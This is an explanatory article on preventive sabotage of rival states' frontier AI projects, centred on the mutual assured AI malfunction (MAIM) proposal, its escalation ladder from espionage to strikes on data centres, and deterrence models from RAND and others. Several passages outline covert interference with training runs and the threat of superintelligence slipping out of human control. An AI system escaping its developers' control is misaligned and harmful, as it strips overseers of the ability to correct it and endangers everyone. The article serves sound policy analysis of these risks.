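# Preventive sabotage and coercive nonproliferation against rival AI projects

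## What preventive sabotage is, and why AI projects could be targets

In AI policy, preventive sabotage means disabling or slowing another state's most advanced AI project before it produces a system that other states could not match or stop. The methods under discussion range from cyber operations to air strikes on data centres, and some strategists include denying the rival state computer chips, which would work more slowly. The best-known proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), dates from March 2025 and takes its name and much of its reasoning from nuclear deterrence.

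An imagined case illustrates the choice at issue. An intelligence service tells its government that a state-backed AI developer in a rival country will hand its research over to AI systems within a few weeks. Human researchers there have so far used AI as a tool, but after the handover, AI systems will design their own successors.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, calls such fully autonomous research an "intelligence recursion". It gives the example of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human and that its developer copies 10,000 times. Even if the field sped up only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A country that started six months behind and continued at the old pace would be more than nine years behind after that year. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements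 for AI laboratories, takes a laboratory close to fully autonomous research as a primary use case, and warns that hostile states will have strong incentives either to acquire the capability or to keep rivals from having it.

The government that received the report can spy, sabotage, threaten or wait. Spying might show whether the report is right, but it leaves the project running. Sabotage might stop the project, but it might also start a war if the rival traces it. A threat could work without any damage, provided the rival believes it and has time to change course. Waiting is a defensible bet that recursive self-improvement will achieve less than expected. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take very fast progress seriously, but they note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production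 before they change an economy.

### Prevention, pre-emption and deterrence

An attack on the project would be preventive. A pre-emptive attacker believes the enemy is about to strike and tries to strike first, as Israel did against Egypt in 1967. A preventive attacker faces no imminent strike, but expects the balance of power to turn against it and would rather fight now than later. The usual example is Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. In the imagined case, the rival is preparing a research programme, not an attack. The chance to stop the programme may be about to disappear, and that may be urgent enough to justify acting, but the government would still not know whether the rival would ever use the finished system against anyone.

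A preventive attacker needs a forecast as well as good intelligence. For AI, this means predicting that recursive self-improvement will work, that it will not level off early, that the resulting AI will bring decisive military power, and that the rival will either use that power or lose control of it. All of these predictions are uncertain. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capability cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that current assessments are often wrong. The literature also does not always distinguish between "preventive" and "preemptive". Hendrycks and colleagues define MAIM by "preventive sabotage" but later describe a government superintelligence project as vulnerable to "preemptive attack".

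The proposals emphasize the threat of an attack more than the attack itself. Deterring someone means discouraging a step they might want to take, while compelling them means forcing a step they would rather not take, such as shutting down a programme already running. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND Corporation study of how to prevent aggression between states, describes two classic ways to deter. Deterrence by punishment means threatening costs that will follow even if the forbidden act succeeds. Deterrence by denial means threatening to make the act fail. Most threatened sabotage of AI is denial, because the threat is that the rival's project will not work. A threat against assets unrelated to AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues place at the top of their escalation ladder, is a threat of punishment.

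According to *What Deters and Why*, some classic theorists considered denial more persuasive than the threat of retaliation, because an opponent can see defensive forces in place but has to guess whether someone intends to retaliate. Covert sabotage largely lacks this advantage. A government that reveals its hidden access to a rival's network will probably lose that access, so the rival has to guess whether the government is able to sabotage it as well as whether it is willing to.

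Coercive nonproliferation, the wider category, means stopping others from acquiring a dangerous technology by denial, threats or force instead of by agreement. Policy is rarely purely coercive. *What Deters and Why* notes that in nuclear cases the United States often combines threats, most of them non-military, with benefits and assurances for a state that limits its ambitions. Hendrycks and colleagues use "nonproliferation" more narrowly, for keeping chips and dangerous models from terrorists and small pariah states, and they classify their plans for great powers as deterrence. Under the wider definition, withholding chips from a great power also counts as coercive nonproliferation, because it is a form of denial.

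### Lawful, legitimate, accepted

If a government sabotages a rival AI project, one can ask whether the act was lawful, whether that government had the right to make the decision, and whether other states will accept it. Arguments about AI sabotage tend to conflate these questions, but answering one doesn't settle the other two.

Whether the act was lawful depends mainly on the UN Charter's limits on the use of force. Legitimacy is the separate question of whether the government had the right to decide. Countries with no say in the decision would share the risk of war if the attack went ahead and the risk of a runaway AI if it did not, so it is hard to see why one intelligence service's estimate should settle the matter for all of them. A government that is itself racing to superintelligence also has a weak claim to have bombed a competitor on everyone's behalf.

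Acceptance depends on how others actually react to an operation. Allies may tolerate an unlawful operation because they are relieved by the result. The target state's population may treat a strike as an act of war even if the UN Security Council authorized it. A covert operation can be unlawful even if nobody discovers it and so nobody reacts.

The central claim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects." The paper calls this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and describes it as the default. One can accept that forecast and still think such attacks would be illegal, or that no single government has the standing to order them.

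### What an attacker could reach

MAIM works only if a frontier AI project is fairly easy to find and disrupt. Much of the support for this assumption is physical, since developers train the most capable models on very large clusters of specialised chips, in buildings that need a great deal of electricity and cooling. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, any rack that draws more than 100 kilowatts requires liquid cooling, and older data centres cannot run such equipment without being rebuilt. A developer that loses a site therefore cannot simply move to any available data centre.

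The sites are also enormous. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing in November 2026. Colossus 2 follows with about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects estimates of this kind to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle could plausibly have anything from 740 to 1,450 megawatts, and the order of the three sites is uncertain. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

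Such a place is hard to hide. Epoch AI's researchers use satellite images, building permits and company statements, and when they don't know which chips a site holds, they can estimate its power from the cooling equipment visible outside. An intelligence service can presumably do at least as well. Countries are not equally exposed, though. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, and says it may reach 351 in early 2028. The biggest sites on Epoch AI's list, which is incomplete, are American, and they could be targets under the regime of mutual sabotage that some American strategists recommend.

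An attacker could target the inputs to an AI project as well as its buildings. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models a contest between two states in which each tries to increase its own supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers and to degrade the other's. Some of these inputs take longer to replace than others, and a country with plenty of chips can still stall if it lacks power or water, so an attacker would look for the scarcest input. The model is a diagram of causes and effects without numbers, so it cannot show how much any given attack would achieve. The paper does cite a real case of direct action, Iran's drone attacks on data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

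Chips are the most concentrated input, so a state that influences the few leading manufacturers can slow a rival without acting on its territory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. The Council is arguing there for keeping American export controls, but Epoch AI also expects a large gap. It projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the memory that feeds data to an AI chip) as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a combined gap of roughly a hundredfold.

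### What would survive

Hendrycks and colleagues favour controls on computing because chips are physical objects, while algorithms and data are not. This also limits what an attack can do. A missile can destroy chips and cooling equipment, which a rich state can eventually replace, but the algorithms remain in the developer's code and in the heads of its staff. A trained model's weights are a large file of numbers, and the developer can keep copies in several places.

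The timing of sabotage therefore matters. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that large pre-training runs, the costly first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, could be relatively easy to sabotage. If a dangerous capability needs only a little further training of an existing model, other states may get no early warning and have no good way to interfere. And once AI systems that can automate research exist, a developer might quickly return to a dangerous level of capability with limited computing power. Preventing this would mean deleting those systems, and Barnett and Scher expect that other states would struggle to verify the deletion. In the imagined case, the government is already late, because a developer ready to hand its research to AI systems presumably has those systems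 and may have copied them.

Sabotage may also stop working over time. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that each side strengthens its defences until no usable weakness is left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the deterrent would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

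Sabotage meant to stop one research programme could also cut off unrelated businesses and private users, and damage the property of a company that was not the target. Epoch AI notes that developers may use one data centre to experiment on, train and deploy models, and operators can divide a site among several customers. The owner may also be a different company from the developer. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, for example, and Anthropic as its user. Partly because of the risk to others, Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections and other transparency measures, so that states can tell a destabilizing project from a data centre that merely runs consumer services. Cyber operations can in principle be more selective than bombs, but one that disabled a site's power or cooling would still affect other customers.

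### Two fears, different targets

The proposals respond to the fear that a rival that builds superintelligence might keep control of it and dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including its own people. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that survival is at stake either way. This helps their case, because a worried government then has reason to act without knowing which outcome is more likely, though it still needs to work that out before it picks a target.

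A government that fears domination will target the leading hostile project, however carefully its developers work. Careful work makes the project more threatening, since it is more likely to produce a superintelligence that obeys its owner. Such a government will exempt projects at home and in allied countries, but one that fears loss of control has no reason to do so. It judges a project by whether it is likely to produce a system that nobody can control, so it would no longer have reason to target a rival that had really solved that problem. This fear would remain even if the rivalry were settled. Barnett and Scher argue that even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek a decisive advantage over each other, both might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons.

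Hendrycks and colleagues list the theft of model weights among the covert measures on their escalation ladder. Whether theft helps depends on what the state fears. Theft is attractive to a state that fears domination, because it closes the gap without breaking anything. But if a state fears loss of control, theft makes matters worse, since two governments then hold the dangerous system and each has a reason to hurry.

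Analysts disagree about how much weight either fear deserves. The political scientist James Fearon, whose view Rendall and colleagues include in their survey, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Others think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If they are right, a state that falls behind in AI could still protect itself, and the case for attacking to escape domination would be much weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control the likely result of a full-speed recursion, even with the best existing safeguards, and Barnett and Scher hold a similar view of superintelligence built in the near future. Rendall and colleagues count war as a separate danger of an AI race, alongside being overtaken and losing control, and an attack meant to relieve either fear would increase that danger. A government worried mainly about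 loss of control would also find it easier to start with the laboratories under its own jurisdiction.

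## The proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They wrote it partly to argue against an American crash programme like the "Manhattan Project" suggested by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The Commission wanted the United States to build superintelligence before China could. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected satellites to spot such a project and China to act against it. Even if the project escaped sabotage, pulled ahead and stayed under control, they argued, it might still fail to produce superintelligence, and China would have seen the United States try for a monopoly.

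"Superintelligence Strategy" also rejects a voluntary pause. Armed forces want some of the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the pause, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The paper proposes MAIM as a way for great powers to hold each other back without first having to trust each other.

### From shared danger to deterrence

The argument begins with the dilemma, summarized in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, that a rival's superintelligence is a threat whether or not the rival controls it. The danger from a controlled superintelligence is less obvious, because a nuclear-armed state can already deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks explained that AI might weaken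 this deterrent by helping to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to design a missile defence that works. A state with such tools could strike first with much less fear of retaliation.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry less about any single weapon than about how quickly the leading state could develop and field new ones. They doubt that promises would help, because Russia, for example, would not rely on American assurances that a superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes. The reason Delaney gives in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is that the usual international pressure could no longer hold the United States to its promises once it had a superintelligence.

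Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to disable a threatening project, and think states are able to do so. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and be very hard to expand later. Rivals could still get in through insiders or hacking, or sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI laboratories have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

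A government that understands this should expect to lose its project before completion, so it has less reason to start one. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, states only have to recognize their situation for this deterrent to work, so lengthy treaty negotiations are unnecessary.

The argument also assumes that states will notice when a rival gets close. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* includes this step in its own outline of MAIM, and warns that weaknesses in mutual observation could undermine the whole scheme. And it assumes that the threatened state will give in. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes that assumption explicit by restating the argument as three claims about the United States and China:

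- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- China will then sabotage American AI, delaying it by at least six months.
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

He gives the first claim a probability of about 70%, and each of the other two about 60% if the claims before it hold. The probability that all three hold is therefore about 25%. The numbers are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step toward it is plausible. They also imply about a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down, which is probably the most dangerous outcome.

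### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible hostile measures by severity. The least severe is espionage against a developer's communications, devices and buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services need little reason to do this, since spying on rivals is their job even when the stakes are low. A government that discovers a spy in its AI project therefore learns little about whether an attack is coming.

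The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers might interfere with model training or chip manufacturing so that the finished system performs poorly. The rival has moved from watching the project to damaging it, but the developer may not know. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so a successful attack can look like an ordinary technical fault. This makes a diplomatic crisis less likely, but it also weakens the deterrent, because a developer that thinks it has a software bug will fix the bug and carry on. In reply to a related objection, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur. That may be true of an anonymous attack, but an attack that nobody notices gives the developer no warning.

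In an overt cyberattack, the attacker doesn't hide the sabotage. It might shut down a data centre's cooling, disable a nearby power plant or delete code. The target's government then knows that somebody is determined to stop the project, even if it can't yet prove who, and it may have to respond publicly.

A kinetic attack destroys data centres or the power plants that serve them. An attacker that crosses this threshold signals that it considers the project more dangerous than the risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues think some leaders might reason this way if everything else had failed, but that such strikes are probably unnecessary. *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that they present strikes only as a last resort. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that an attacker could disable the surrounding power plant instead of destroying a data centre.

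The top rungs of the ladder are large-scale attacks on many data centres and threats against assets unrelated to AI. By then the attacker is trying to force the other government to give in, and the dispute has spread well beyond one project.

Other analysts would draw the ladder differently. Barnett and Scher include the destruction of chip supply chains among the extreme measures. Delaney adds the assassination of leading researchers and, going far beyond the original paper, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the continental United States. He thinks each step up is much less likely than the one before. Governments could also easily disagree about the order of the steps. A cyberattack that blacked out a city is lower on the ladder than a missile strike on an isolated building, but it might do more harm.

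### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to need maintenance, as they argue MAD did. The United States and the Soviet Union feared that good missile defences would tempt one of them to strike first, so in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 they agreed to limit such defences and stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to preserve their vulnerability to sabotage in a similar way.

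"Superintelligence Strategy" first recommends making sure that every side knows the escalation ladder and knows that the others are prepared to use it. Otherwise, a government that suffers a cyberattack on its AI project might mistake it for the start of a general war. The paper also recommends that states develop better cyberattacks against AI projects, so that nobody has to resort to missiles. This could make a war less likely, but states may also be quicker to sabotage each other's projects if doing so causes little diplomatic damage. The ladder also works only if the states on it are fairly rational, which is one reason the paper recommends chip controls that keep large stocks of AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremists.

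Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he wants new AI data centres built far from large cities, as the superpowers' missile silos were during the Cold War, so that an attack on the machines does not also harm people. Power supply matters as much as distance, because an attack on a power plant that serves both a remote data centre and a city would still harm the city.

The most contentious measure is to leave large data centres unfortified against attack. Hendrycks and colleagues consider fortifying them extremely expensive and unwise. Even a rumour of it could make a rival think that a bid for dominance had begun, so they propose formal understandings against fortification. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks extended the argument to information security. He said that keeping a superpower out would take American laboratories years of work and might require them to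 dismiss their Chinese staff. This would make them less competitive, and he thought the resulting secrecy would make the standoff less stable.

That advice conflicts with the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is meant to protect laboratories from the most capable states. Delaney accepts the conflict and lists forgoing security at that level among the policies for people who want MAIM to work. The advice is also hard to reconcile with another part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which recommends that developers guard model weights against terrorists and other rogue actors. A laboratory would have to keep out criminal groups while remaining vulnerable to Chinese or American intelligence, and nobody can be sure that only the intended spies will exploit a weakness.

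Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of sabotage also gives each side leverage to demand inspections, which would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. A state that lets inspectors in lowers its own risk of attack. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. Because human inspectors at a data centre might learn commercial or military secrets, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could examine the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating a forbidden kind of model. They called this idea speculative. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja described work on verification as early but promising.

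The paper also mentions joint off-switches as the multilateral counterpart of sabotage, just as verification is the multilateral counterpart of espionage. If it worked, such a switch would presumably let states halt a project on terms they had agreed in advance, without having to attack it.

### A forecast and a policy

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the default regime and also recommends that governments strengthen it. Delaney calls these claims "descriptive MAIM" and "normative MAIM", and notes that some people who replied to the paper have confused the two.

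The descriptive claim that the regime is a "default" is best read as a forecast of what states will do once their leaders take superintelligence seriously, although the word can suggest that the regime already exists. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China was already thinking in these terms. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as security officials grasp the stakes, and compare it with MAD, which would have seemed absurd to many people in 1930. Barnett and Scher say only that such a regime "may be a default".

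People who believe the forecast have more reason to accept the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja answer several critics by saying that the dangers these critics describe, such as a premature attack based on poor intelligence, come from the race to superintelligence and not from MAIM. That defence works if states would threaten sabotage anyway, since MAIM would then only add some order to a conflict that was already coming. But if states would otherwise leave each other's projects alone, a government that announced a policy of sabotage would create part of the danger.

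The proposal could also help make its own forecast come true. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the main task was to spread the idea, so that it would be available and well understood when leaders began to worry about AI. Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to succeed should make China more aware of and concerned about the risks of racing to superintelligence.

One can also believe the forecast and oppose the policy. According to Delaney, a government that expected sabotage but still wanted to win the race would harden its data centres, invest in ways to spread training across many sites, and commit itself to severe retaliation, which is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. He thinks reasonable people can disagree about which course is better, because they disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be, how they would value a future shared with China,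 and how hard alignment is, meaning the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some missile strikes to get one, while someone who expects MAIM to lead to nuclear war would put avoiding escalation first.

### Retaliation and prevention

The threats in MAIM and MAD work differently, although the Center for AI Safety newsletter says that MAIM mirrors MAD. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he used the acronym largely as an allusion to MAD, to draw attention to a shared vulnerability.

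Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to disable a rival's AI project before completion, even though the rival has attacked nobody. A nuclear strike would be hard to mistake for anything else, but a state considering sabotage under MAIM has to judge how far a rival's research has progressed and where it will lead. MAD has failed if a state ever has to retaliate, while sabotage that stops a project could count as a success for MAIM.

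Hendrycks and Khoja draw a similar contrast, describing MAD as retaliation and MAIM as preemption (strictly speaking, prevention). They compare MAIM to US action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM therefore does not depend on being able to retaliate after an attack or on knowing who carried it out, and that critics who judge it by the requirements of nuclear deterrence are using the wrong standard.

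The same difference removes one source of MAD's stability. Two nuclear powers that do nothing remain safe from each other as long as both can retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that does nothing while its rival works may lose its last chance to act, so it must keep reconsidering whether to act. MAD also remains in force, since Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as an additional vulnerability between superpowers, so the saboteur and its target could still destroy each other with nuclear weapons.

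Hendrycks's own comparisons do not always fit the distinction. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he likened MAIM to the deterrence by retaliation that keeps China from taking down the American power grid, and said that the United States would probably respond to such an attack in kind.

### The restatement of September 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja published their reply to critics in *AI Frontiers*, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and the Center for AI Safety funds. Their strongest new claim is that the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war." Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this describes the pursuit of total dominance, and that a state threatening to sabotage such a project is defending itself. They consider the threat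 proportionate when a rival seeks power that could defeat nuclear deterrence. Their argument is about strategy and does not settle whether building an AI system could legally justify self-defence.

The claim also applies to the authors' own country, the United States. "Superintelligence Strategy" says that most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, and it quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, on turning a temporary lead into a lasting advantage. If Washington backed such a plan, Beijing could use the paper's argument to justify sabotaging it.

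Other critics had complained that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it has one, the intelligence recursion, which in their view would clearly warrant sabotage. David Abecassis had objected that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, too soon for anyone to react. They answer that most projections allow months or years, and that with good inspections, states could set an earlier limit. They also defend some vagueness. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. But they agree that a threat to act at "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which people define in many ways, would be too vague to influence anyone.

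Several critics doubt that the threat would stop a determined rival. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even if it didn't, because each escalation would show the rival how alarmed others were, and the cost of protecting its project would leave it less to spend on research. If the rival protected the project anyway and refused to negotiate, other states would have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions". That last inference is weak, since a government might protect its data centres simply because other governments had announced that they were prepared to attack them.

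### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They expect that states seeking the benefits of more capable AI will accept more transparency and verification over time, since this would reduce the risk of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can hold off destabilizing projects "for some years" until states move to a deterrence regime they can verify. In its minimal form, MAIM requires no new treaty, but the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. In the proposal, deterrence is a route to such agreements, because wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt unless they could detect violations and stop them.

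Hendrycks suggested to Frazier and colleagues that, in the meantime, countries could keep competing in robotics, chip manufacturing and drones. He did not rule out superintelligence permanently, and thought states might tolerate a project much later if it was more multilateral or if its benefits were clearly shared.

In a successful outcome, as Delaney describes it, the United States and China negotiate a long joint slowdown and increase their AI capabilities together. The slowdown's value would depend partly on whether researchers used the extra time to solve alignment. It would also depend on verification, because a government that could not check its rival's compliance would have a reason to start a secret project first.

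## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a government that foresees sabotage to abandon its race for superintelligence. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, think the threat would give that government little reason to stop. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, the analysts write that halting AI development has "essentially the same costs" as suffering a maiming attack, since the state loses its programme either way.

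Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can influence how a state develops AI even if it can't stop the state from trying. If rivals reserve sabotage for especially risky methods, above all fully automated AI research, a government has a reason to use safer ones. A state that gave up the risky methods would still have an AI programme, though a slower one, so it would lose more from sabotage than from restraint.

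### How large the penalty must be

A small model with invented numbers shows how much depends on what the state has to lose. Racing pays if

(1 − d)V − C > dP

where d is the chance that sabotage disables the project, V is the value of the prize, C is what the state spends and cannot recover, and P is any penalty beyond the loss of the project. A state that doesn't race gets zero.

Suppose V is 100 and C is 10. Delaney's first two estimates (70% and 60%) imply a 42% chance that China both fears losing its power and sets American AI back by at least six months. Using 42% for d favors MAIM, because a project that loses six months is not necessarily disabled. Even so, racing is worth 48 before any penalty, so deterrence needs a P above about 114, which is more than the prize. With no penalty, the chance of sabotage would have to exceed 90% to deter racing.

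Other assumptions change the answer considerably:

| Assumption | Penalty needed if d = 0.42 | Chance of sabotage needed with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 114 | 90% |
| The state has already spent the 10 | 138 | 100% |
| A sabotaged project still yields half the prize | 164 | Even 100% is too low |
| The state loses 50 to its rival unless its project succeeds | 183 | 93% |
| A state that holds back keeps a slower programme worth 30 | 43 | 60% |

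The last row represents Hendrycks and Khoja's reply. A worthwhile alternative to racing cuts the penalty needed to deter a rival by more than half, which suggests that a threat would work better alongside an offer. The second-to-last row represents a government that expects its rival to dominate it if it stops racing. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this fear would make states extraordinarily hard to deter, and that "Superintelligence Strategy" itself describes the stakes in these terms.

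A large penalty would have to come from attacks on something other than the AI project. Abecassis warns that this would turn MAIM from deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which strategists generally consider more likely to escalate. He also says the model may be too pessimistic because it assumes that leaders weigh average outcomes, whereas real leaders are often averse to risk and might not spend a fortune on a project they would probably lose.

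### Delay and close followers

Sabotage might only slow a project down. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. According to MIRI, developers also track an AI's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. In the deterrence model, a sabotaged project that keeps more than a tenth of its value still covers its costs, so even a guarantee of sabotage would not deter it without an added penalty.

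Abecassis draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, but both continued development at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He calls the sample limited. The results of such games also depend on how much damage the organizers let an attack do.

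Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the RAND analysts' view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit them all, since the largest training runs need the largest sites. But a developer that could move to its second-largest site would lose time and perhaps little else. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack, so a threat of sabotage might encourage it to hurry.

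How much a delay helps the saboteur depends on who else is racing. A saboteur that is six months behind catches up by delaying the leader six months. But if a third developer is close behind the leader, the sabotage may only change which rival wins.

Wildeford and Delaney think a close race would also weaken the motive for sabotage, because a state that can keep up has less reason to risk war. They put China about six months behind the United States during 2022–2025, and thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Mueller makes a similar point in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Beijing might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first and then put the technology to better use, in which case an attack would disrupt the research China hoped to copy.

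A reply posted below Wildeford and Delaney's article defends MAIM by arguing that even a short lead could become a large gap in capability during a recursion. The reply also counts theft as a maiming attack, because theft narrows that gap. The first point is reasonable if a recursion moves as fast as the MAIM proposal predicts. But theft is a weak deterrent, since a developer that expects a rival to steal its system may still want to build it. A government that fears loss of control would also gain little from delaying only the leader, because the other projects would keep running.

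### Hiding and hardening

A government that expects sabotage can protect its project instead of abandoning it. Suppose the government in the original case spends another 20 on defences, cutting the chance of successful sabotage from 42% to 20%. The penalty needed to deter it then rises from about 114 to 250.

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could also deliberately obscure its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination. Mueller mentions the option of placing likely targets near civilian populations so that an attack looks more likely to escalate. Hendrycks wants AI data centres far from cities, but a government that takes the threat of sabotage seriously may have a reason to build them closer.

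Mueller notes that a state pays most of the cost of protection in advance, that tighter security and duplicated facilities slow the work, and that an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a threat can divert resources from research even if nobody carries it out. But the rival might still continue, especially if it thought the prize was large enough to justify spending on both protection and research.

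Hendrycks and Khoja expect an opaque, heavily hardened race to cause panic and uncontrolled escalation, so they want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable. Some RAND analysts recommend nearly the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to deter AI-related conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr would combine resilience with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI progress, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence by requiring both sides to stand ready to strike first, when peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike.

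Much of this disagreement is about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, so no single moment would be worth a war. In that case, vulnerable data centres would mainly invite attack. But if recursive self-improvement produced a sudden leap, well-defended data centres would protect a bid for dominance. Mazarr accepts that a single sharp threshold could change this assessment, but he considers one unlikely.

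### Two formal models from RAND

The model above covers one state's decision and takes the risk of sabotage as given. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries whose choices affect each other. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety, without knowing what the other has chosen. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of developing AGI first, where x is below one half.

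When the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With illustrative values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, the left side is 16. If the shared cost is less than 16, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If the cost is more than 16, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual racing remains stable too, because a country whose rival is already accelerating will bear the shared cost anyway and can still improve its own chance of coming first by accelerating.

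This game does not include sabotage, but one can add it by changing x. If the threat of sabotage cut an accelerating country's chance of coming first from 70% to 60%, the gain from accelerating would fall from 16 to 8. With a shared cost of 10, that would make restraint stable. This result is much more favourable to MAIM than the first model's, because here a cautious country can still win the race and receives something even if it loses. The calculation also leaves out the risk that sabotage leads to war.

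Abraham and colleagues then let the race continue over many rounds, each with some chance of AGI. Suppose the shared cost is 10, so that accelerating still offers a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives, and that countries commit to a pace until then. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round, restraint is stable when the baseline pace earns at least about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. At 50%, the baseline pace has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as both sides come to think that AGI is close, which is also when MAIM would matter most.

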